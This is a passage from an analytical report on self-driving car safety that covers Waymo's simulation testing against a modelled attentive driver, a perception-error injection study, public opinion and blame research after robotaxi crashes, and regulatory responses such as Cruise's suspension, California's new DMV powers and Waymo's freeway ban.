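Waymo's main experiments replace the average human driver with a model called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". The modelled driver is sober and always looking at the danger, although all real drivers look away sometimes.

The hardest part of the model is deciding when the driver reacts. In a laboratory, a light comes on and a clock starts, but *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out that real traffic often has no clear starting signal. Waymo's researchers start the clock when another road user first does something surprising. They stop it when the evidence of danger is complete, and call the time between the two the ramp-up time. From recordings of real crashes and near misses, they then fit a straight line:

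response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time.

With a hypothetical intercept of 0.3 seconds and a slope of 0.8, a driver would respond in 1.1 seconds to a parked car that takes one second to show that it is pulling out, and in 0.46 seconds to one that lurches out in 0.2 seconds. A model with one fixed reaction time would get at least one of these response times wrong.

After responding, the modelled driver brakes at up to 8.3 metres per second squared, reaching that level in just under 0.3 seconds. The simulator also runs versions in which the driver swerves left or right while braking, and keeps the best of the three results. This makes the model harder to beat, because a real driver has to choose one manoeuvre without knowing how it will end.

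*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo used the model before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. The company ran its software through more than 13,000 scenarios in which another road user did something surprising. Just under half involved a pedestrian or cyclist. In each of 35 groups of scenarios, the software had to have no more collisions than the modelled driver, and no more collisions likely to cause serious injury. It met that standard, and Waymo (2022) called its performance comparable to or better than the model's.

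Grouping prevents a good record with cars from hiding a poor one with cyclists, but the software can still do worse than the model in individual scenarios. Waymo also sets the standard itself by choosing the intercept, and it chose a stricter one for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles. At 30 mph, an extra 0.2 seconds before braking adds 2.7 metres to the stopping distance, which can easily make the difference between stopping in time and hitting someone.

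### The fatal crashes in Chandler

Waymo also tested its software on simulations of real fatal crashes. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them without knowing who the client was. The researchers excluded crashes that involved heavy vehicles, happened on roads with speed limits above 45 mph, or happened in places whose layout had changed, which left 72. They then put Waymo's simulated car in the place of one driver at a time.

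In 52 simulations, the car replaced the driver whose surprising action had started the crash, and it avoided every collision. This was to be expected, because software with a rule to stop at red lights will normally stop at them. The result mostly confirms that the simulated car did not repeat the human driver's mistake, and the real car may still make mistakes of its own.

In the other 39, the car had to respond to someone else's mistake. In three of these, another vehicle ran into it from behind and it could do nothing. In 20, it drove cautiously enough beforehand that no emergency arose. That left 16 emergencies, in which the researchers compared Waymo's software with the modelled driver:

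| | Waymo's software | Modelled driver |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided, of 16 | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in the risk of serious injury | 93% | 84% |

The difference in collisions is only two cases, and both would favour Waymo a quarter of the time if the two drivers were equally good. The injury results are stronger evidence, because Waymo's software had the lower risk in all six cases where the modelled driver crashed. All six involved someone turning left across the car's path, and in three the modelled driver had not begun to brake or swerve before the impact.

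The modelled driver always approaches the danger at the speed Waymo's car had chosen. In one Chandler case, this gave the model a higher injury risk than the original human driver, who had been going slightly slower. This assumption probably also explains why Waymo's comparison after the Santa Monica collision took the approach speed as given. The comparison can show that Waymo's software reacts faster than an attentive person, but not that it approaches danger as carefully. This is a large omission because cautious driving beforehand prevented more of the Chandler collisions than emergency reactions did.

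A newer model, ReD (short for "reference driver"), may fill part of this gap. Waymo (2026), which introduced it in June, says it can also anticipate risks and avoid entering a conflict. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes the underlying model. The simulated driver constantly predicts what might happen next, usually assuming that others will follow the rules. When events depart from its goals and predictions, a measure of surprise builds up, and once that measure passes a threshold, the simulated driver makes a new plan.

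The researchers set the model's parameters by hand to match human behaviour in two kinds of emergency: a car braking ahead and an oncoming car crossing into the lane. They then tested it with the same parameters on a third, a car failing to give way at an intersection. All three tests concern reactions to sudden danger, so they provide little evidence about how slowly a careful driver would pass a school. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can try the model on such cases.

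### Who chose the dangers

Waymo's engineers built their scenarios from crash databases, recordings of human driving, their own test drives and a systematic list of possible conflicts. For San Francisco, they added pedestrians breaking out of crowds, scooter riders swerving out of crossings and a person jumping from the back of a double-parked lorry.

Waymo later checked the collection against 419 events from road testing in which a test driver had taken over and a simulation showed that the car would otherwise have collided. The collection had missed 106 of them (25%), including 46 in which vehicles left parking spaces or driveways in ways the engineers had not thought of. Waymo added the missing cases, but one in four is a high share to miss after years of testing, and the check could reveal only dangers that its test cars had already encountered.

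Waymo saw no need to include many cases in the comparison that the modelled driver would easily avoid, because they would not separate good performance from bad. However, a person lying in the road or a bus of unusual length might be easy for an attentive human and hard for software. Kusano and colleagues leave such failures to Waymo's other methods, such as replaying recorded driving with new software. They also exclude sensor failures and any later crash that the car causes among other vehicles by braking or stopping.

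Every scenario starts with somebody else's surprising action, so these tests could not have caught most of the faults in Waymo's recent recalls, such as those involving flooded roads and school buses with their stop arms out. A company's cars can pass 13,000 of these tests and still have a serious fault in how they drive when nobody else makes a mistake.

Outside testers also have to choose which cases to test. The Michigan skills cover types of crash that account for 63% of crashes in the surrounding county, and the simulated weather was always dry. But an outside tester has less reason than a company to avoid the cases that the company finds difficult.

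### Giving a car false perceptions

The Michigan team gave the software perfect information, whereas *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of deliberately corrupting it. The simulated car had to cross a one-way street on which five other cars had priority. In 8,695 runs, it received the usual, slightly imprecise information. In another 9,661, the researchers could also add one of six errors to the information passing from the perception program to the program that controlled the car.

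| Error | Odds of a collision, compared with normal runs |
|---|---|
| A real car goes undetected | 5.20 times |
| Part of the view is blocked | 4.92 times |
| Cars appear at the wrong angle | 2.52 times |
| A car appears that does not exist | 2.23 times |
| Information arrives 0.3 or 0.6 seconds late | 1.81 times |
| Cars appear at the wrong distance | 1.46 times (could be chance) |
| All six together | 3.09 times |

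The published figures imply that about 1.3% of normal runs ended in a collision, compared with about 3.9% of runs in which an error could occur. The true effect of an error is probably larger, because in half of the second group the program decided only once, at the start of each run, whether the error would occur. The probability was between 1% and 50%, and on average more than four in five of those runs had no error.

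Nascimento and colleagues also found that the car passed closer to other vehicles, at an average of 7.0 metres instead of 8.6. This result is doubtful because their statistics imply that the distance fell by nearly as much when the error had a 1% chance of occurring as when it had a 50% chance. Something else probably differed between the two sets of runs. The collision figures do not have this problem, because they depended strongly on how likely the error was.

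The deliberately simple control program looked for a gap in the traffic and adjusted the car's speed to reach it. A commercial ADS compares several sensors and tracks objects over time, so it would probably cope better when a car briefly disappeared from the sensor data. The ranking of the errors is more useful than their size, but it may apply only to this kind of crossing. Failing to detect a car is worse there than detecting one that isn't there, but on a fast road with a lorry close behind, braking for a nonexistent car could be just as dangerous.

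Other researchers have deliberately misled cars' sensors. In experiments that Nascimento and colleagues cite, they made lidar, and systems that combine several sensors, miss or misplace real objects or report false ones. Accidental faults produce the same errors, so some of the same defences should help, such as slowing down when sensors disagree. But the frequency of accidental faults is no guide to the risk of an attack, because an attacker can choose the moment when an error does the most harm.

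### The gap between simulation and the road

A simulator can misrepresent how the car behaves. Waymo feeds its software recorded or simulated sensor data, and assumes that each program runs about as slowly as it ever does on the road. Before each new driverless launch, it also repeats about 70 scenarios on a track, using soft dummies. The simulator must produce at least as many collisions as the track does, so that any error overstates the number of collisions. The check is sensible but covers only roughly one scenario in 200, all of them ones in which the car can safely hit something soft.

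End-to-end software makes realistic sensor data more important. A pure end-to-end network has no object list that testers can correct or add errors to, so they have to generate realistic camera images instead. The network might react to a flaw in those images that a person wouldn't notice.

People are harder to simulate accurately than cars. In the Michigan competency test, a car that cuts in keeps a constant speed whatever the tested car does, whereas a real driver might brake or change their mind. Models based on ordinary traffic also may not reflect how people behave around robotaxis. For example, a pedestrian might step out in front of one because they expect it to stop.

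Even an accurate count of simulated collisions can mislead. In one group of simulated scenarios, a new version of Waymo's software collided with pedestrians more often than the previous version. Engineers found that the new version braked early and hard where the old one had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian. They kept the new version because it was more cautious and still met the standard. They may well have been right, but the decision depended on their judgement of which behaviour would be safer on a real street, where pedestrians are less predictable than in simulation.

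Some accidents involve events that simulations leave out. A test that ends at impact cannot show a car then driving off with a person underneath, as one did in San Francisco. A simulation of one car at a traffic signal that has lost power cannot show hundreds of cars waiting for the same few remote assistants.

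## How people judge accidents caused by machines

Simulations also leave out the public's reaction to a death, and that reaction can end a programme whatever its average safety record. Researchers have studied it by comparing polls taken before and after real accidents, and by asking people to judge invented ones.

### Opinion before and after Tempe

In January 2018, two months before an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, 36% of Americans thought self-driving cars were less safe than human drivers. About two weeks after her death, 50% did, according to Morning Consult's *Americans Less Trusting of Self-Driving Safety Following High-Profile Accidents* (2018). Each poll had about 2,200 respondents, so the rise is far too large to be sampling error. But a Tesla driver using driver assistance had also died in a crash on 23 March, so the second poll reflects reactions to both deaths.

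The motoring association AAA found a similar change. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) reports that the share of American drivers afraid to ride in a driverless car fell from 78% in early 2017 to 63% that December, then rose to 73% by April 2018.

Much of the effect wore off quickly. *Automated Vehicle Failure* (Tapiro, Wyman and colleagues, 2022) reports an online survey that happened to open about two weeks before the crash. By the end of April, 1,409 people had answered it. People's general impression of the cars, their trust and their acceptance all fell after the crash and recovered in about a month. Their sense of how safe the cars were also fell and had not recovered when the survey closed six weeks after the crash.

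Tweets suggested a larger change in opinion. Penmetsa, Sheinidashtegol and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of the autonomous vehicle crashes on public perception of the technology*, analysed 1.7 million tweets from the 15 days before and after the two crashes. Among tweets about self-driving technology, the negative share rose from 14% to 46%. This is weak evidence about opinion, because a tweet that merely reports a death can score as negative.

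The earlier death of a Tesla driver who was using driver assistance had much less effect. After news of it broke in 2016, consumer interest in self-driving fell by only about three points, according to Insurance Journal's *Effect of Tesla Crash on Public Views of Driverless Cars* (2016). A commentary that Stanford CIS published in the month Herzberg died suggests a possible reason: few people use Tesla's system, but almost everyone is a pedestrian.

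Nobody seems to have polled Americans on their trust in human drivers after an ordinary fatal crash, so there is no direct comparison. But about 37,000 people died on American roads in 2018, roughly 100 a day, and none of those deaths made people doubt human driving in general. People evidently lose more trust in machines after a machine causes a death than they lose in human drivers after a person causes one.

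Some of that difference is reasonable. Suppose a test fleet kills someone after driving 3 million miles. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have had only about a 3% chance of a death over that distance, so the accident is real evidence that the fleet is less safe. One more death among the trillions of miles that people drive is almost no evidence about how safe human drivers are. It is less reasonable to think worse of every company's cars because of Uber's, because crash rates differ widely between operators.

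The Cruise accident's effect on public opinion is harder to trace. Fewer than half of San Francisco voters supported driverless cars in the city in 2023, and two-thirds did by July 2025, according to The San Francisco Standard's *How San Francisco became Waymo-pilled* (2025). GrowSF, a political group with backing from the technology industry, commissioned both polls. Waymo opened its service to everyone in the city between the two polls, so they cannot isolate the effect of the accident. At most, they show that Cruise's accident and concealment did not turn the city against driverless cars for long.

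### Blame when a person shares the driving

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) had people read about invented crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. In the main cases, the car had a human driver and a machine driver, one driving and the other responsible for stepping in. Participants rated each driver's blame on a 100-point scale, and in most of the studies they also rated how far each had caused the death.

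When only one of the two made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that one, whether it was the human or the machine. When the first driver headed for the pedestrian and the second failed to intervene, they blamed the human more:

| Study | Participants | How they learned of the crash | Extra points of blame for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short description | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short description | 17.5 |
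| 3 | 389 | Short description; the car had to hit either one person or five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Mock newspaper article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, nationally representative | Mock newspaper article | 2.6 |

The effect appears in every study, but it is tiny in the largest and most representative one. Study 5 repeated Study 4 with a different sample, so most of the drop from 10.7 to 2.6 probably comes from the change in participants.

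In the same work, participants gave a machine 75.6 points of blame when it drove alone and killed the pedestrian, but 59.5 for the same mistake when a human supervisor was also supposed to be watching. A robotaxi company that removes the supervisor should therefore expect to take more of the blame.

Polls in 2018 showed that trust in driverless cars fell after the Tempe crash, even though much of the press coverage dwelt on the distracted operator. People can therefore blame the person and distrust the machine at the same time. The polls are some evidence against Awad and colleagues' worry that the public would react too weakly to such crashes, and that juries would excuse the manufacturer and blame the person.

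A real jury did something similar in August 2025, in a case about a death involving Tesla's driver assistance. It assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla, according to the website AI Standard of Care. But it also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which Tesla has to pay alone, as Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay* explains. Tesla's share came to about $243 million, or about three-quarters of the $329 million total.

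Other experiments on shared driving disagree. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers and colleagues, 2022), 250 people read five vignettes and mainly blamed the driver, though they accepted that the automation had left the driver less able to intervene. *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (Society for Risk Analysis, 2021) describes a study with the opposite result. Small changes in how a story presents each driver's job may be enough to change whom people blame more.

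### Blame when nobody is driving

The results are more consistent when the car drives itself. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found in two studies that people blamed both human drivers and automated cars less when the situation was harder, but blamed the automated car more at every level of difficulty. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* (Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2023) found that people blamed the automated car more and trusted it less in five of six scenarios.

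Legal training does not stop people from judging self-driving cars more harshly than human drivers. *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2022) reports experiments with 967 trial judges. In one, 531 judges considered a pedestrian's injury claim, according to the University of Richmond's *“Cruise”ing for “Waymo” Lawsuits* (2023). Half read that sunlight had blinded a human driver, and half read that the vehicle was a robotaxi with a human supervisor. The judges held the robotaxi more liable. Prejudice may not be the only reason, since a judge might expect a car with radar to cope better with glare. But the judges also rated identical injuries as more serious when a self-driving car had caused them, which a difference in sensors cannot explain.

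People can hold a company liable even when its car did not cause the accident. In experiments on such cases, participants focused on the fact that the person in the car had no control. They imagined that a human driver would have avoided the collision, and judged the company more liable than a human driver or the maker of an ordinary car. Those who distrusted the technology were more likely to reason this way. This is a problem for Waymo, because most of its injury crashes begin with other people's mistakes.

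Zhai found in *Not in Control, but Liable?* that people held the occupants of driverless cars more responsible than they held taxi passengers. They expected the occupants to have foreseen what might happen, though they did not think the occupants had more control.

A South Korean trial could show how much preventability matters. In *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability* (Cho and colleagues, 2026), 4,200 people act as mock judges of night-time collisions. Another 2,000, added in March 2026, assess the same cases in everyday language instead of legal terms. The cases differ in whether the automated car has the latest safety equipment, such as an infrared camera, and in how much the injured person was at fault. The trial finished the same month, but its registry entry gives no results.

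### What invented accidents leave out

Awad and colleagues accept that participants' answers in these experiments may be affected by knowing that nobody has died, but they cite research suggesting that this distorts people's predictions of their own behaviour more than their judgements of other people's. They also point out that real accidents come with upsetting details, opinion columns and statements from community leaders, which all shape how people react.

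Vignettes also tell readers which driver made the mistake, whereas this can be uncertain after a real accident. Investigators took 20 months to publish their account of Tempe. The vignettes also leave out what the company did next. In San Francisco, Cruise's failure to mention that its car had dragged the victim probably damaged trust as much as the collision did. Nobody knows how many passengers or votes would be lost because of an extra 10 points of blame.

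### The safety people ask for

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, measured how safe a driverless car must be before people would ride in it. In a national sample of 1,745 Americans, only 11% would ride in one that had 10% fewer accidents than the average driver, the threshold in RAND's early-release policy.

One cause may be that people overrate their own driving. The median American respondent thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. To someone who believes that, a car 10% safer than average seems more dangerous than driving themselves. Even Waymo's 68% reduction in police-reportable crashes is only slightly larger than the 66% reduction the median respondent imagined.

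In the last of their three studies, 1,925 people said what percentage of drivers a taxi should be safer than. On average, they answered 79% for a driverless taxi and 68% for a human taxi driver. They therefore asked 11 percentage points more of machines, but most of their strictness applied to any driver, human or machine. The researchers also told half the participants that people tend to overrate themselves. Those participants lowered their rating of their own driving by 12 points and asked less of human taxi drivers, but their demands on driverless cars barely changed. Overconfidence is associated with high demands on driverless cars, but correcting it does not seem to reduce them.

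### Fear, willingness and experience

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 and found that 71% would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, while 7% would be very or extremely comfortable (*5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, 2026). AAA's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (2025) reports that 53% of drivers would not choose to ride in a robotaxi. In the same survey, about six in ten were afraid of self-driving cars and 13% trusted them, up from 9% a year earlier. The sample was 888 people, according to Kelley Blue Book, so the rise in trust could be mostly chance.

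Fear of driverless cars doesn't always mean refusing to ride in one, and price affects the choice. HeadTopics' *Poll* describes a November 2026 poll in Toronto that asked people to choose between two $20 rides arriving at the same time, one with a human driver and one from Waymo. The human driver got 71% and Waymo got 15%. When Waymo was $5 cheaper, its share rose to 27%. The poll recorded only what people said they would choose, and Waymo has no passenger service in Toronto.

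Pew found that 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car would be very or extremely comfortable in one, compared with 5% of those who had not. But people who are already comfortable are more likely to try one, so the ride itself accounts for only part of the gap. The 40% figure also comes from only about 250 riders.

Asking riders whether they changed their minds partly avoids this problem. In a Cox Automotive survey from autumn 2026, 83% of riders said riding had improved their view, according to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026). Among those who had never ridden, 64% wanted the cars to be "significantly safer" than a human driver. The figure for riders deserves some doubt because 18% of the sample claimed to have used a robotaxi, according to Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*.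 That would be nearly 50 million adults, but Waymo gives about 26 million paid rides a year, many of them to the same people. Batur and Pendyala surveyed 8,567 adults early in 2026 for *America Meets the Self-Driving Car* and found that about one in 14 had ridden, which is much closer to Pew's 5%.

Polls of whole cities include people who never ride. In Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*, 42% of 1,077 voters called self-driving cars a good thing, 18% were negative and 39% had mixed feelings. In Texas, 36% of people polled in Austin considered the cars safe, compared with 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Poll*. The cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin. Living among the cars seems to make people more favourable towards them even when they make such mistakes, although people in Austin may have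 been keener from the start.

### Whether a stricter standard is fair

Shariff and colleagues attribute the high demands to a psychological bias that they consider dangerous, because people who refuse cars that are somewhat safer than average go on driving themselves, and more of them die. They also warn companies against promising safety, because people react especially badly when something meant to protect them causes harm. In an experiment they cite, people preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of failing to one with a 1% chance of failing and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself, even though the second was almost twice as good. By the same logic, a car advertised as a lifesaver may lose more trust after a death than one advertised as convenient.

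The opposing view is based on who controls the risk. A nervous driver can slow down in the rain, but a robotaxi passenger cannot make the car do so, and a pedestrian never agreed to the risk. The company can reduce the risk for everyone by changing the software. Harvard's Belfer Center wrote that the public's fears "are not unfounded", and Stanford CIS argued that developers must show they deserve the trust placed in them. The Texas poll suggests that many people want oversight more than a ban. In it, 80% to 83% of respondents wanted companies to report every collision, and 72% to 79% wanted fines for malfunctions, though the group that ran the poll campaigns for stricter rules.

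Requiring driverless cars to be "significantly safer" than human drivers is also sensible because a small improvement takes far more driving to confirm than a large one. Rating the same injury as worse because a machine caused it is harder to defend. The bias argument also has a gap, because Shariff and colleagues asked people what they would ride in, not what they would allow on the road. Someone who refuses to ride in a robotaxi could still want a drunk neighbour to take one instead of driving.

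At a conference in October 2025, an interviewer asked Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, whether society would accept "a death potentially caused by a robot". Mawakana replied, "I think that society will", according to The Independent. She added that the company talks about when such a death will happen, not whether, and that the challenge is to make sure society holds companies to a high enough standard. Daily Dot, which reported the remarks, said many people found them callous.

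Most attitudes recovered quickly after Tempe, which gives Mawakana's prediction some support. But Uber's programme did not survive, so public acceptance of the technology may not save the company responsible. The two deaths in crashes involving Waymo cars since 2025 have not tested the prediction, because another driver or rider set off both crashes. A death from a fault that Waymo already knew about, such as failing to stop for a school bus, would be a much harder test. Franklin and colleagues found that people blame an automated car less when the situation was difficult, and they may be less forgiving here because stopping for a school bus is not difficult.

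## What regulators did after accidents

Public trust can recover within weeks of an accident, but a lost permit or a new rule lasts much longer. Regulators would have adopted some of the rules that follow accidents anyway. The evidence that an accident led to a rule is strongest when officials cited the accident, had not already planned the rule, and used it to address something that went wrong in the accident.

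### Arizona after Tempe

Arizona had attracted Uber by placing few requirements on companies testing driverless cars. In December 2016 the California DMV revoked the registrations of 16 Uber test cars because the company refused to apply for a testing permit. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey welcomed them. On 26 March 2018, eight days after Elaine Herzberg's death, Ducey suspended Uber's testing and called the video of the crash disturbing.

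The accident plainly caused that order, but the order applied only to Uber, which had already stopped testing. Less than three weeks before the crash, Ducey had signed rules for the whole industry. They let a company run cars with nobody at the wheel once it stated in writing that the cars could obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition. Those rules stayed in force after the accident, and the legislature passed a similar law in 2021.

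The NTSB can only recommend changes. In 2019 it asked NHTSA to make every company testing on public roads submit a safety assessment, and to evaluate the assessments. It asked Arizona to require companies to submit an application explaining how they would deal with inattentive operators, and to have experts review it before testing began. NHTSA left the assessments voluntary, and Arizona kept relying on companies' own statements. The accident ended Uber's testing in Arizona but changed very little of the state's law.

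### Federal crash reports

The Standing General Order of 2021 came three years after the Tempe crash and was only weakly connected to it. NHTSA wanted prompt information about crashes involving driver assistance as well as driverless cars, and by then Tesla's driver-assistance crashes were a larger concern.

The June 2025 amendment was part of a programme to reduce the burden on developers, not a response to an accident. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and they need not report minor ones that cause less than about $1,000 of damage. This has little effect on comparisons of crash rates, since researchers had to discard most minor collisions anyway, but it does more to hinder the early detection of faults. Waymo's 2025 recall followed a series of low-speed collisions with gates and chains, and a company might now leave some similar collisions out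 of its reports.

Regulators also have to enforce reporting deadlines. In its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla that it was auditing the company because Tesla had submitted many crash reports several months or more after the crashes.

California has protected itself against further cuts to federal crash-reporting requirements. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, explains that companies must now send the DMV crash reports in the federal format, and would have to continue even if the federal government dropped its own requirement.

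### Cruise's permits and fines

In August 2023, Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews, froze at junctions and collided with a fire engine. The DMV's only formal power was to suspend or revoke a permit, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. On 24 October, 22 days after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, the DMV suspended both of the company's driverless permits. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe to operate and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

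The accident and the concealment both contributed to that decision, and nobody can say for certain whether the DMV would have acted on the accident alone. The fines that followed are easier to interpret:

| Date | Authority | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | Withholding information about the accident |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
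| November 2024 | US Department of Justice | $500,000 | A false report meant to influence a federal investigation |

All three authorities punished Cruise for what it had told officials or left out, but none fined it for driving on with a woman under the car. The fines came to about $2.1 million, which was tiny compared with the billions that General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing the permits hurt the company far more, and it never regained permission to carry passengers without a driver.

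By June 2026 the DMV had acted formally against only one other developer, Pony AI, according to the Assembly briefing. In October 2021 one of the company's test cars hit a road divider and a sign. A tiny rounding error had caused a diagnostic program to flag the car as being in the wrong place, and the ADS shut down less than 2.5 seconds before the crash. The DMV suspended Pony AI's driverless permit, and the company recalled the three cars that had the fault.

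### California's new powers

The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. It can now reduce a company's fleet, hours or operating area, bar its cars from certain roads or weather, or require a person aboard. According to the Assembly briefing, these powers mirror the voluntary deal with Cruise in 2023. The DMV published its first draft of the rules in August 2024, ten months after suspending the company. The Cruise episode was therefore very probably one of the reasons for the rules.

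The San Francisco power cut, when city staff struggled to reach Waymo by telephone, strengthened the case for new emergency rules that were already planned. The DMV had formally proposed them in April 2025, eight months earlier. The requirement for a dedicated telephone line comes from a 2024 state law, which followed complaints from San Francisco's public safety officials about blocked streets. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds.

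Emergency officials can also send a company an electronic order to keep its cars out of an area. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says cars already inside must leave. The company has two minutes to send its cars the instruction, but they may still be unable to get out. During the power cut, many driverless cars were stuck behind other cars.

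Companies must also report "immobilizations", including whether several of their cars stopped at once. These reports could supply the missing count of mass stoppages, but a stop qualifies only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. On the natural reading of that definition, Waymo would have had to report only about 64 of its 1,593 long stops during the power cut, because in the other cases the cars started driving again by themselves.

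### The freeway order

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Footage shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

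The DMV barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November and announced the order six days later. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order restricts both the deployment permit and the driverless-testing permit. Nobody was hurt in either incident that prompted the order, so the regulator was, unusually, acting on near misses.

The California DMV based its order on an "imminent hazard" to public safety. Its rules, set out in the *Order to Adopt*, normally require 30 days' written notice before a restriction. Two clauses let the DMV skip the notice when it finds an imminent hazard, and the DMV's public statement does not specify which one it used. Waymo had five days to request a hearing, which the DMV would have to hold within 21 days, but a request would not suspend the order.

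The DMV had a strong case. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the DMV said the incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that followed the incursions of 18 May. Waymo's cars had been running the remedy from its June recall for more than four months. The company answered that nobody had been hurt, and it has often pointed to its low crash rate. But its published comparison leaves out freeways, so that rate is weak evidence of how its cars behave around road workers there.

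Waymo can return to freeways when it has shown that it has fixed the faults. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the company must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The DMV has not published a pass mark, such as a number of closures the cars must handle without error. The order has no end date, but the rules require the DMV to lift it once the agency is satisfied.

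Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. The wider pause makes sense if the cars there run the same software. Waymo said it would continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. This was the company's second freeway pause of the year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*.

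The order is narrower than anything the DMV could have imposed before April. Under the old rules, it could formally only have left the freeway service alone or suspended a permit that covered all of Waymo's driverless rides in the state. Koopman approved, calling the order "more of a firm hand than we've seen before" in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). He expected Waymo's main loss to be airport trips.

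### Self-certification and the Cybercab

No federal official approves a new car before an American manufacturer sells it. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA can investigate afterwards. These standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, but not how well an ADS drives, so Waymo can fit its system to an ordinary car without asking NHTSA's permission.

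The difficulty comes with cars built without controls for a human driver. For example, the standard for car brakes requires a foot control. Tesla's Cybercab has no brake pedal, steering wheel or mirrors, but Tesla certified that it met every standard and put it into service in Austin on 3 September 2026. The next day NHTSA began auditing the certification. The audit covers an estimated 1,000 cars, though Texas had only 45 registered at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Tesla’s Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe*.

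NHTSA wants to know whether Tesla decided that some standards do not apply to a car with no driver. A manufacturer's certificate of compliance would mean little if each company could decide which standards apply, although there is a reasonable argument that some don't, since a pedal is useless when nobody is there to press it. A finding against Tesla would concern the car's equipment and would not show that its software is dangerous.

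Zoox had already tried the same route. It said in a letter that it had certified its cars in good faith on a reasonable reading of the standards, but recognised that NHTSA considered pedals, mirrors and windscreen wipers compulsory. In 2025 the agency let the company demonstrate its cars on public roads on condition that it did not charge fares.

On 30 July 2026 NHTSA went further and exempted Zoox from parts of eight standards. NHTSA (2026) granted the exemption until 31 July 2028 on the basis that the car is at least as safe overall as one that complies. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Its remote staff must be in the United States, according to Carrier Management (2026), and it must publish maps of where its cars operate.

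Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a law firm's summary, lists further conditions. Zoox must keep its cars off the road in bad weather, report traffic citations and lane departures every month, and be able to order the whole fleet to stop if NHTSA identifies an imminent risk.

Waymo faces no equivalent federal conditions, although it drives far more. NHTSA could attach such conditions to an exemption, but Waymo's cars have pedals and so do not need one. The strictest federal supervision of driverless cars therefore depends on whether a car has a brake pedal, rather than on how it drives.

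That supervision could soon disappear. In June 2026 the Department of Transportation proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for cars that only an automated driving system can drive (Popa, 2026, *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*). An October proposal would do the same for manual turn signals (Land Line, *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles*). NHTSA has also proposed or planned changes to standards on mirrors, wipers and several other parts. None of these changes responds to an accident.

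Individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once the changes to the equipment rules are complete, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. The agency is also funding a three-year, $5 million project to help develop the first standards for how well an automated driving system drives. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, expects the first of these by the end of the Trump administration, in January 2029. If the equipment rules change before the driving standards are in place, companies could for a time need no exemption and have no federal driving standard to meet.

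Morrison has been stricter about how driverless cars behave on the road. In a July letter, he told developers to deal at once with "a clear pattern" of the cars interfering with emergency crews. Zoox then recalled its fleet of 105 cars because they might not detect heavy smoke. Both were direct responses to incidents, though his agency was removing other rules that month.

### The bills in Congress

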